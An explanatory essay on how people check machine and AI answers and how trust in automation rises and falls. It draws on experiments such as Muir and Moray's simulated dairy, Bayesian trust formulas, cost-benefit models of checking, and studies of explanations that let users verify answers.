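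The same gap between the question someone can check and the question they care about is common in programming. Cunningham lists "whether code passes a specific test" among the things that take little effort to verify, and whether it meets its specification among those that take a lot. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for code that identifies leap years and tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2028. Code that only checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass, but it will wrongly identify 2100 as a leap year. Laypeople can check only part of whether a website like Instagram works properly, though Wei says any of them can verify this quickly. They can see whether a photograph appears when they upload it, but not whether the site stores their password safely.

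Passing a test is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the test catches more mistakes. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, and the correct ones always pass.

| Faulty programs the tests catch | Programs that pass | Faulty programs among them | Share of passes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 of 10 | 98 | 8 | 8% |
| 8 of 10 | 92 | 2 | 2% |

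Someone who sees only that a program passed can't tell which row applies. Training can also move a model from one row to another. Suppose the tests catch 8 of the 10 faults, and the developers then train the model until all its programs pass. If it learns to avoid only those 8 faults, it will produce 98 good programs and 2 bad ones. The programs are better, but the tests can no longer help anyone find the bad ones. In terms of Wei's list, the score no longer follows quality closely enough.

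Machine-checked proofs leave less room for this, but still some. A mathematician who writes a proof in the formal language Lean can have a program confirm that each step follows from the last. Cunningham counts such proofs as easy to verify and ordinary written proofs as hard. But the program only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to read that statement and decide whether it expresses the intended theorem.

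Cunningham expects documents of all kinds to come with checklists showing that several language models have confirmed that the facts are accurate or the logic is consistent. Cunningham also recommends asking a model for a way to verify its answer. This is good advice when the model suggests something a person can run or look up. If the check is another model's approval, the reader must still decide how far to trust that model. Approval from several models is better than approval from one only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

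### From sudoku to other people's intentions

Answers can be arranged roughly from the easiest to check to those that nobody can ever check.

| Example of an answer | What a person can compare it with | When |
|---|---|---|
| A completed sudoku, or a machine-checked proof | The rules | Seconds |
| "The contract allows 30 days' notice", with the clause cited | The contract | Minutes |
| "This contact will land at the civil airport" | Where it goes | Within the hour |
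| "The government will fall before June" | Events | Months |
| "Replace the fuel pump now" | What would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes | Never, for a single case |
| "The pilot meant that turn as a threat" | Indirect evidence, which people may read differently | Perhaps never |

How hard an answer is to check depends on who is asking. A lawyer can check a machine's reading of a lease clause in a minute, while a tenant may read the same clause and still not know what it permits. Forecasts given as probabilities are also harder to check than they seem. If a machine gives a government a 70 per cent chance of falling and the government survives, the forecast may still have been right, since events with a 70 per cent chance fail to happen three times in ten. To judge the machine, one would need to collect many of its 70 per cent forecasts and see whether about 70 per cent of them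 came true, which could take years.

Economists know the difference between the airport and the fuel pump from studying ordinary purchases. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished the qualities a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the cut of a coat, from those they discover only by use, such as whether it keeps out the rain. Economists call goods of the second kind experience goods. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not know even after using them. Car repairs are the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain that a customer whose car runs again knows the problem is gone, but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it.

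Advice to replace a fuel pump is a credence good in this sense, whether it comes from a mechanic or a machine. Suppose a ship's engineers use an aid that recommends which pumps to replace. They will find out if it wrongly recommends keeping a pump, because the pump will fail. But if it wrongly recommends replacing one, the new pump will work and they will notice nothing. An aid that recommended replacing every pump on the ship would never appear to be wrong, so the engineers' experience would make it look better than it was, however long they used it.

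Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the folk advice to ask the mechanic for the old part. Getting it back proves that the mechanic replaced it, and a customer who can tell a worn part from a sound one also learns whether it needed replacing. Skill can therefore turn a credence good into something the buyer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. One would expect this if surgeons operated unnecessarily on patients who can't tell whether they need surgery, but it isn't proof, because doctors may be healthier than other people.

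The economists are mainly concerned with experts who cheat. That may not be a problem with a machine, although a company that sells both the aid and the pumps might have a reason to cheat. The engineers would have the same difficulty even if nobody cheated, because they can't observe what would have happened to a pump they replaced. If the risk was small enough, they could leave a random sample of the pumps marked for replacement in place and count how many failed. That would measure how good the aid's recommendations were in general, but it wouldn't show whether any particular pump they had replaced would have lasted.

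### When the check is an expert's own judgement

Often people can check a machine's answer only against an experienced person's judgment. For example, a radiologist looks at a spot the program has marked and decides that it is not a sign of disease. This check is only as reliable as the radiologist's judgment, and people can have strong intuitions even in fields where nobody's intuitions are reliable.

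Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein, who had studied experts whose intuition worked, agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that do go with what the expert is judging, and the expert must have had enough practice and good enough feedback to learn them. Fire commanders meet both conditions when they sense that a building is about to collapse. So did nurses in a neonatal unit who could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition because a share's price already reflects any useful public information. Experts who make long-term political forecasts also fail it, and in a study by Philip Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

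Kahneman and Klein also discuss a review by the psychologist James Shanteau of which professions develop real expertise. Livestock judges, test pilots and photo interpreters did, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at only some parts of their work. An auditor, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much less so at spotting fraud. The same auditor might be well placed to overrule a program about an unpaid invoice but not about a suspicious one, so the person checking a machine needs expertise in the particular task.

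The radar aid labels 90 contacts in 100 correctly. Suppose an operator judges each contact separately and overrules the aid whenever the two disagree. If the operator alone is right 95 per cent of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently, the operator will be right in about two disagreements out of three. If the operator is right 80 per cent of the time, the aid will be right in about two out of three. At 60 per cent, the aid will be right in six out of seven, and the operator would reject 36 of its 90 correct labels to correct 6 of its 10 errors.

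An operator who has never had feedback doesn't know which of these figures applies, and feeling certain is no guide. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt sure of them. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, even when that information is poor. They recommend judging an opinion by how regular the environment is and by the person's history of learning it. For some kinds of decision, the machine has the better record. In 1954, Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas in about 20 studies. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, so a clinician who overrode one would usually have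 made the forecast worse.

Feedback can also mislead when the process of making or acting on a prediction causes the outcome that seems to confirm it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician examined suspected patients' tongues by hand without washing in between, and so gave them the disease. Something similar could happen on the ship if the aid labels a harmless aircraft a threat. The crew may aim a targeting radar at it, and the alarmed pilot may turn sharply. The operator will then see the turn as proof that the aid was right.

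## How checked answers build and break trust

What people see a machine do affects how far they trust it, and that trust affects what they see next. When a contact that the radar aid labelled "friend" lands at the civil airport on schedule, the operator will probably trust the aid a little more and be slightly more willing to follow its next label without radioing the contact. But each skipped call is a lost chance to catch a mistake. A bad label can lead the operator to stop using the aid, which leaves fewer chances to see it do well.

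### The simulated dairy

*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for Europe's air traffic agency, traces experiments on trust in machines to Neville Moray's group in Toronto, and especially to Bonnie Muir's doctoral work. Muir had people run a simulated plant that pasteurised milk. Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), which describes how raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk that comes out at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as output, hotter milk burns and is wasted, and cooler milk returns to the vat. A pump sets the flow, and the operator can control it by hand or leave it on automatic.

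In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) studied how six male engineering students trusted an automated pump while operating a plant. The pump's response to a setting could be exact, wrong by a constant amount, or erratic, and so could the display of its rate, which made nine versions of the plant. Muir and Moray report that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that made no difference to the plant's performance. A bad display also made operators distrust the same pump's controls, which worked perfectly, but not other, independent parts of the plant.

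Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it, so they were more likely to miss a fault in a pump they trusted.

Muir and Moray tested only six students. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment twice, with 12 students each time. In the first repeat, which kept data from nine of them, average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with an erratic one. Errors in the pump's actual control had no clear overall effect on trust, although they affected how much milk the operators processed. Trust seems to have depended more on the faults people could see than on those that affected production. Use of automation also varied widely between the experiments. Muir and Moray's students left the pump on automatic for 12 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the first repeat and 27 per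 cent in the second.

The repeats also cast doubt on Muir's well-known finding that trust begins with faith. Muir had expected operators to judge first whether the pump was predictable, then whether it was dependable, and only later to develop faith that it would cope with new situations. The six students' ratings suggested the reverse order. In Jieun Lee's experiments, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at almost every stage, including the start. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, describe this failure to replicate as a reason for further attempts.

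### An equation for trust

John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar plant to study how trust changes from one moment to the next. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, operators ran a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings in 1992. With its products multiplied out, it is:

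Trustₜ = 0.570 Trustₜ₋₁ − 0.740 Faultₜ + 0.296 Faultₜ₋₁ + 0.062 Performanceₜ − 0.013 Performanceₜ₋₁

Here t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous trial. Performance is how well the operator and the automation do together, as a percentage of the best possible result. Fault is a code from 1 to 4 for how far the machine departs from the operator's setting, where 1 means 15 per cent and 4 means 35 per cent.

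Suppose an operator's trust has settled at 8. A fault with code 3 then appears, and performance drops by 20 points for one trial before the operator learns to work around the problem. The equation gives these levels of trust:

| | Before | Fault appears | 1 trial later | 2 trials later | 3 trials later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault lasts one trial | 8.0 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Fault continues | 8.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

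Trust falls at once and then recovers, quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. In the second row, trust rises slightly even though the pump is still faulty, because the plant is producing normally again. Similarly, Lee and Moray found that their operators' trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and partly recovered while the fault continued.

In Lee and Moray's model, a fault can affect trust for several trials, because trust on each trial depends partly on trust on the previous one. About 57 per cent of a change in trust remains on the next trial, 32 per cent on the one after, and 6 per cent after five trials. Kelly and colleagues' interpretation that only the one or two most recent experiences affect trust is therefore slightly misleading, although Lee and Moray did find that adding data from earlier trials did not improve the model's fit.

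The equation describes changes in trust better than it describes levels. If the plant ran perfectly for long enough, the equation would put trust at 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10. The equation also doesn't show whether trust changes with time or with the number of events. Each of Lee and Moray's trials took six minutes, so trust would recover half of a lost point in about seven minutes. Raeth and Reising applied the same coefficients to a fighter pilot in 12-second steps, which cuts the recovery time to about 15 seconds. They accept that the results would be more accurate with the original interval.

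There is also disagreement about whether trust recovers completely. The equation implies that it eventually does after a brief fault. In a review, Jieun Lee reports that trust did not return to its earlier level among the operators in Lee and Moray's own study, but that it did among drivers of partly automated cars in several studies. In one of these, trust fell only briefly after requests for the driver to take over, and it kept rising during the error-free driving.

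### Trust and self-confidence

An operator who trusts a machine may still prefer to do the job by hand. In 1994 Lee and Moray therefore modelled how much people use automation with a second equation:

Useₜ = φ Useₜ₋₁ + A₁ (Trustₜ − Self-confidenceₜ) + A₂ Bias + random variation

In the first term, which represents habit, φ is the share of the previous trial's use that carries over. Bias is the person's general inclination toward or against automation, and A₁ and A₂ are weights. An operator who rates their trust in the pump at 7 out of 10 and their own skill at 9 will tend to take over, while one who rates them at 5 and 3 will tend to leave it on.

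In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) reports that this model, based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers. Jieun Lee's second repeat of the milk experiment gives the model weaker support. Operators left the pump on automatic 26 per cent of the time when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, and 36 per cent when their trust was higher.

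Faults in the machine lower an operator's trust in it, while accidents under the operator's own control lower self-confidence. Operators can adjust the right attitude only if they can tell whose fault a bad result was, which Kelly and colleagues note is not always easy. Because the two attitudes respond to different events, an operator who takes over by hand keeps learning about their own skill but may learn little more about the machine's. If they do well, the gap between self-confidence and trust widens, and they have even less reason to switch the machine back on.

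### Why one mistake outweighs many successes

Many studies find that a mistake lowers trust more than a right answer raises it. A perfectly rational person would show some of this difference too, although it looks like a bias.

Imagine someone who knows nothing about an aid and considers every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives a simple formula for the success rate they should expect:

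Expected success rate = (right answers + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2)

Before seeing any answers, the person expects the machine to be right 50 per cent of the time. After nine right answers in a row, they expect 10/11, or 90.9 per cent. If the tenth answer is also right, the estimate rises to 11/12, or 91.7 per cent. If it is wrong, the estimate falls to 10/12, or 83.3 per cent. A mistake moves the estimate ten times as far as a right answer because the person already expected the machine to be right. After the mistake, they would need to see ten more right answers in a row to get back to 90.9 per cent.

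For an aid that is usually wrong, the same formula gives a success more weight than a mistake. Mistakes count for more with most decision aids only because those aids are usually right.

People often react more strongly than this. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Guo and Yang that uses the same kind of formula but lets each person weight successes and failures differently. If the mistake in the example counts as three, the estimate falls to 71.4 per cent, and the person needs 30 more right answers to recover. On data from an earlier experiment, this model predicted people's trust better than Lee and Moray's equation did.

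Giving mistakes extra weight can be sensible. The formula assumes that the machine's ability never changes, but a mistake may mean that something has just broken. Kelly and colleagues discuss experiments by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which trust in automation dropped abruptly after a fault and recovered as the automation ran without faults. The experimenters thought the abrupt drop was reasonable in an industrial plant, where an operator who waits for a second or third failure may wait too long. A similar argument applies to people who can do the job themselves and use the machine mainly to save effort. The engineer Victor Riley suggested to Raeth and Reising that a pilot in this position will quickly switch off a failed system and be slow to turn it back on, since flying by hand a little longer means only more work.

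### Which mistakes do the most damage

A person who sees a mistake also forms a view of why it happened. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether they showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own verdict. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

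Unfortunately, the explanation raised trust even when the aid did not deserve it. An explanation can make errors seem less alarming without helping anyone recognise the next one. A more useful explanation tells people when to expect errors, for example that the radar aid struggles in rain. Kelly and colleagues cite other experiments by Dzindolet's group in which people had to tell friendly forces from hostile ones, and did better when told which conditions cause errors. They see the same thing in air traffic control, where controllers who understood the limitations of an alert for aircraft on conflicting courses, and could see its benefits, came to rely on it despite its known faults.

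Mistakes on easy tasks are particularly damaging to trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with an automated aid that made mistakes either only on hard tasks or on easy ones too. According to a summary by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, people judged the aid more harshly when it failed on easy tasks, and they also disagreed with it more often on the hard ones, where they most needed help.

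A colleague who misses a soldier standing in an open field will probably also miss one behind a bush, but a machine may find different things difficult. A program that compares camera images pixel by pixel might overlook the soldier in the field because of glare, yet detect the one behind the bush better than any person could. People who conclude from a mistake on an easy task that the machine is generally incompetent are assuming that it finds the same things difficult as they do. Users make the same assumption when they expect a chatbot that can do advanced calculus to manage simpler calculus.

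A machine's mistake can reduce a person's trust only if the person notices it, and people do not always notice or reject wrong advice, even in easy cases. Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with advice from a simulated recognition system that was more than 90 per cent accurate. In one version, the system made mistakes only on pairs that people working alone judged correctly more than 89 per cent of the time. Participants still often failed to correct these mistakes, and they also overruled many correct answers.

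*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the best-known research on how people react to a machine's errors, reports five experiments in which people chose whether their pay would depend on forecasts by a statistical algorithm or by a human. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

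The Bayesian formula can't easily explain this. Suppose someone expects the algorithm to be right 99 times in 100 and the human 80 times in 100, and holds each belief as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier forecasts. One mistake by each lowers the estimates to 90 and 73 per cent. The algorithm loses slightly more because its mistake is more surprising, but it is still the better choice. To prefer the human, the person must have drawn some further conclusion, perhaps that the algorithm will keep repeating its error while the human will learn from the mistake.

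Later work suggests that "algorithm aversion" is too broad a name. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These people had generally not watched the algorithm fail. Dzindolet's students also began by trusting the aid, which suggests that people turn against machines because of the errors they see, not because they dislike machines from the start. In a follow-up, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that this aversion could be reduced by letting people adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. Even slight adjustments made people much more willing to use it.

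### How many right answers are enough

Successes build trust slowly, but people may still trust a machine sooner than its record justifies. Suppose the operator has checked all 30 of the radar aid's answers and found them right. The expected success rate under the Bayesian formula is 31/32, or 97 per cent. But an aid that is wrong one time in ten would also give 30 correct answers in a row about 4 per cent of the time, so the operator cannot yet rule out an error rate near 10 per cent.

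Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If there are no errors in n checked answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The number comes from asking which error rate p would produce a perfect record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

To show that the error rate is below 1 per cent, the operator needs about 300 answers in a row without a mistake. How long this takes depends on how many answers the operator can check.

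| Perfect record | Error rate it still allows | Time at 100 checked answers a day | Time at 4 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 answers | About 10% | Less than a day | 7½ months |
| 300 answers | About 1% | 3 days | More than 6 years |

The right-hand column might describe an intelligence officer who uses an aid to predict what foreign governments will do, and who learns the outcome of four predictions a month. A single mistake lengthens the wait to almost ten years, because the officer then needs about 470 answers to rule out an error rate above 1 per cent. By then the officer will probably have changed jobs, and the aid will almost certainly be a different one.

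The rule also assumes that every check would reveal a mistake. If the checks catch only half of the aid's errors, 300 clean results are consistent with an error rate of 2 per cent. The rule further assumes that the checked answers are typical. Three hundred labels from clear days provide very little evidence of the aid's accuracy in storms, and three days of checking may not include a storm.

Few people do this arithmetic, and they don't always need to. If mistakes do little harm, 30 checked answers are enough. But when mistakes are rare and do serious harm, a good record has to be very long before it justifies much trust.

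### Outcomes that nobody sees

These calculations all assume that the person sees a fair sample of the machine's answers. In practice, what they see often depends on what they do. An operator who investigates only the contacts that the radar aid labels as threats will find it right 55 per cent of the time. The aid's overall accuracy is 90 per cent, but the operator sees every false alarm and hardly any of the aid's successes.

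The effect lasts longer when people must follow an answer to find out whether it was right. Suppose 100 operators, each right 80 per cent of the time alone, try an aid on five cases. They keep using it if it gets at least four right, and otherwise give it up for good. If the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, about 8 of the 100 will, by chance, see it do badly and give up a machine that is better than they are. They no longer see its results, so nothing corrects their opinion. If the aid is right only 60 per cent of the time, about 34 will, by chance, see it do well and keep it. But they go on seeing its results, and if they keep count they will soon discover how bad it is. This kind of feedback therefore corrects excessive trust but lets unwarranted distrust persist.

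The opposite happens when following an answer hides its errors, as it did for the ship's engineers who replaced every fuel pump the aid told them to replace. In such cases, the people who trust the machine are the ones who never learn about its mistakes. Before relying on experience with a machine, it helps to ask which mistakes that experience could have revealed.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, studied a task in which people searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, people chose whether an automated assistant or a human commander would provide an arrow to help them. The assistant answered at once but was right only 70 per cent of the time, while the commander took five seconds and was always right. Someone who chose the commander learned nothing new about the assistant on that trial.

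The researchers modelled people's choices as the result of ordinary memory, with no special mechanism for trust. The model stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. When a new decision comes up, it recalls similar experiences and blends their outcomes into an expectation, in which stronger memories count for more. The strength of a memory is:

Activation = log(Σ tⱼ⁻ᵈ) + noise

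Each tⱼ is the time since an occasion when the person had or recalled the experience, and d sets how fast the experience fades. If d is 0.5, a common choice, an occasion 100 minutes ago adds a tenth as much to the sum as one a minute ago. The model's estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to the ratings people gave.

Forgetting of this kind wastes evidence if the machine stays the same, but it helps when the machine changes. Suppose an aid has been right 297 times in 300, and then an update reduces its accuracy to 80 per cent. After another 50 answers, 40 of them right, its overall record is still 96 per cent. An operator who weighs every answer equally will trust it far too much. An operator who remembers only the last ten answers will notice the change much sooner, but will judge a stable machine poorly. An aid that is right 90 per cent of the time gets ten in a row right about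 a third of the time.

Knowing about the update helps, but it doesn't replace the lost evidence. If an update could have changed anything, the count of checked answers should start again from zero. If an intelligence officer sees four outcomes a month and the aid changes every six months, the officer will never have more than 24 checked answers for any version. Even if all 24 were correct, the true error rate could still be about 12 per cent.

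Chatbots have both problems, since developers update them often and users see the outcome of only some of their answers. Users do seem to learn when they get feedback, as they did in the 2026 experiments on AI assistants that were consistently wrong. Muir and Moray found the same loop in the dairy. But an experiment in which people find out whether each answer was right shows how they learn under unusually good conditions.

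The loop's effect over months or years is less clear. Renata and Lee point out in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that researchers usually assume trust within a team will converge, but their studies typically last only hours or days. On a long mission, such as a flight into deep space, small early differences might instead grow until team members hold quite different views of the same machine. The 8 unlucky operators and their 92 colleagues would hold such different views after only five answers each.

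## How people decide whether to check

An operator who doubts a "friend" label can radio the contact, but the call takes time that the operator could spend on other contacts. Checking has a price, and sometimes it is sensible not to pay it. As a simple rule, a check is worthwhile if:

Chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss from acting on the error > cost of the check

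Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs $100, a check costs $5, and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. If 10 per cent of the machine's answers are wrong, a check saves 0.10 × 0.80 × $100 = $8 on average, more than the $5 it costs. If only 5 per cent are wrong, a check saves $4 on average, and the person is better off accepting the answer unchecked.

| Answers wrong | Average saving from a check | Worth checking? | Errors that slip through, per 100 answers | Total expected cost per answer |
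|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | Yes | 2 | 7 |
| 5% | 4 | No | 5 | 5 |
| 2% | 1.6 | No | 2 | 2 |

When the error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the person's expected cost falls from 7 to 5 per answer. But the person also stops checking, so the number of errors they act on rises from 2 to 5 in every 100 answers. With these figures, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate drops below 6.25 per cent. Without checking, the error rate must fall below 2 per cent before the person acts on fewer errors than they did when it was 10 per cent.

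### Checking for longer, or doing the work oneself

The rule assumes that a person either checks an answer or doesn't. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who also chooses how long to check. Suppose each minute of checking finds half of the remaining errors, a minute costs 1, and an error still costs 100. If 16 answers in 100 are wrong, the first minute spent on each answer saves 8 on average, the second saves 4 and the third saves 2. A fourth would save only 1, the same as its cost, so the worker stops after three minutes, with 2 errors in 100 left. If the machine improves until only 8 answers in 100 are wrong, the worker stops after two minutes, again with 2 errors in 100 left.

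The better machine saves a minute per answer but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. *Counting the Bandages* predicts this for any worker who knows the error rate and still finds some checking worthwhile. It also predicts that making answers easier to check will help more. If the machine supplied sources or tests that let the worker do a minute's checking in thirty seconds, the worker facing 16 errors in 100 answers would stop after two minutes instead of three and miss only 1 error.

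People decide whether to check based on what they believe the error rate is. A worker who thinks 4 answers in 100 are wrong, when 16 are, will stop checking after one minute and miss 8 errors. One who thinks 2 are wrong won't check at all. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of workers who choose whether to hand a task to an AI. Some of these workers rationally delegate work they would have done better themselves, and more do so if they believe the AI succeeds 70 per cent of the time when the true figure is 65.

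People can also do the work without the machine. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the AI and verify its answer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compares the first two options and shows that the effort of working alone can make it rational to follow an AI that is less accurate than oneself. Suppose someone would be right 95 per cent of the time, the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, and each error means a loss of 100. Working alone reduces the average loss by 10, so it isn't worthwhile if the effort is equivalent to a loss of 15. The paper proposes paying people a bonus for deciding independently.

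### When someone else bears the loss

So far, the person who decides whether to check has also borne the cost of mistakes. Suppose a clerk uses the aid to answer customers' questions, and a wrong answer costs the customer 80 and the clerk 20. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong, a check still saves 8 on average, but only 1.6 of that goes to the clerk, who bears the full checking cost of 5. The clerk therefore accepts every answer. Customers receive 10 wrong answers in every 100, compared with 2 if the clerk checked, and the average total cost per answer is 10 instead of 7. The clerk would check only if more than 31 per cent of the answers were wrong.

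An employer could pay the clerk to check, but would have to offer more per error caught as the machine improves. If the clerk bore none of the loss and received a bonus for each error caught, the bonus would have to exceed 62.50 when 10 per cent of answers were wrong, and 625 when 1 per cent were. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a more general result by Bastani and Cachon, that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. It adds that even well-motivated supervisors have a limited capacity to check. If AI tripled the number of applications to a review agency, and better screening halved the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals would still rise by half.

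Courts can shift the loss back to those who could have prevented it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and staff, and describes a case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also punished lawyers whose filings cited cases made up by an AI. But a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI fabrications by May 2026, so the threat of punishment is evidently not always enough. Even if the penalty is severe, a lawyer who thinks a chatbot never invents cases has no reason to look them up.

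### Five experiments with mazes

People may not weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in the way assumed in these models. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to decide which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right about 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback and then did the main series without it, so that their opinion of the AI would stay fairly stable. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

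The first experiment used easy, medium and hard mazes, which measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Half the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while the rest also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could find the mistake. Checking the route takes about as much effort as solving a small maze alone, but far less than solving a large one. The researchers therefore expected the highlighting to reduce over-reliance only in the medium and hard mazes.

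The second experiment varied how hard the explanation was to use. Some people received the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), which contained the same information as the highlighted line but took much more effort to follow. The fourth experiment varied the reward, paying 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

| What changed | Size of maze | Effect on over-reliance |
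|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route added | Easy | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route added | Medium | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route added | Hard | Lower |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Medium and hard | Lower |
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer | Hard | Lower |

Written directions were no better than no explanation. In a small, exploratory third experiment, the highlighted line turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers.

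In the fifth experiment, participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find out how many credits people would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

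The experiment with rewards is the best evidence that people choose how carefully to check, because it changed only the reward. Highlighting a route reduces the effort of checking, but it also makes errors easier to spot, so the lower over-reliance in the hard mazes could mean that more people checked, or that the same number checked and caught more errors. The results for the medium mazes contradicted the prediction. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the highlighting to save much effort, which is plausible, but they had expected otherwise.

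The explanations in these experiments were also unusually good, since every wrong answer came with a visible fault, such as a line through a wall. When a machine recommends a medical treatment, its explanation can rarely reveal an error so conclusively.

### Explanations that let people verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the machine's answer. The paper sorts 29 earlier results, including the maze experiments, by whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether person and machine together did better than either alone.

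| | Together better than either alone | Together not better |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 3 | 21 |

In the three exceptions, people did better than either alone even without the explanation, when they saw only the machine's answer and its confidence.

Most explanations in this research show which parts of the input influenced the machine. A program might call a film review positive and highlight the words "wowed" and "stunned". Those words aren't enough for the reader to confirm the answer, because the review may go on to call the film terrible. But if a program states that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at once, whether or not the program used that sentence to reach it.

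A machine that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that identifies images correctly only 10 per cent of the time, with explanations that always reveal whether it is right. People could accept its correct answers and work out the rest themselves. This would raise a person's accuracy from 80 per cent to 82 per cent, or from 50 per cent to 55 per cent.

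An explanation can also help by showing that a machine is unreliable. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to ignore it. Fok and Weld accept this objection but think such cases are rare, because a machine can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. A doctor may also reject a correct diagnosis because the machine gave a bad reason for it. A doctor who rightly rejects the program's answer still has to make the diagnosis alone.

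A more serious problem is that verification comes in degrees. If a route passes through a wall, that route is wrong, but another may lead to the same exit. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a valid route to one of them proves very little, while the shortest routes to all three would show which is nearest. Fok and Weld describe such a spectrum, but their table has only two categories, and they assigned the studies to them after the results were known. A stronger test would have other people rate how far each explanation allowed verification before seeing how well it worked.

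In the medium mazes, the highlighted route revealed every error, but over-reliance did not clearly fall, so letting people verify an answer is not enough. They also need a reason to use the explanation and enough knowledge of the task to understand it. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will offend again, no explanation could let people verify the answer in advance.

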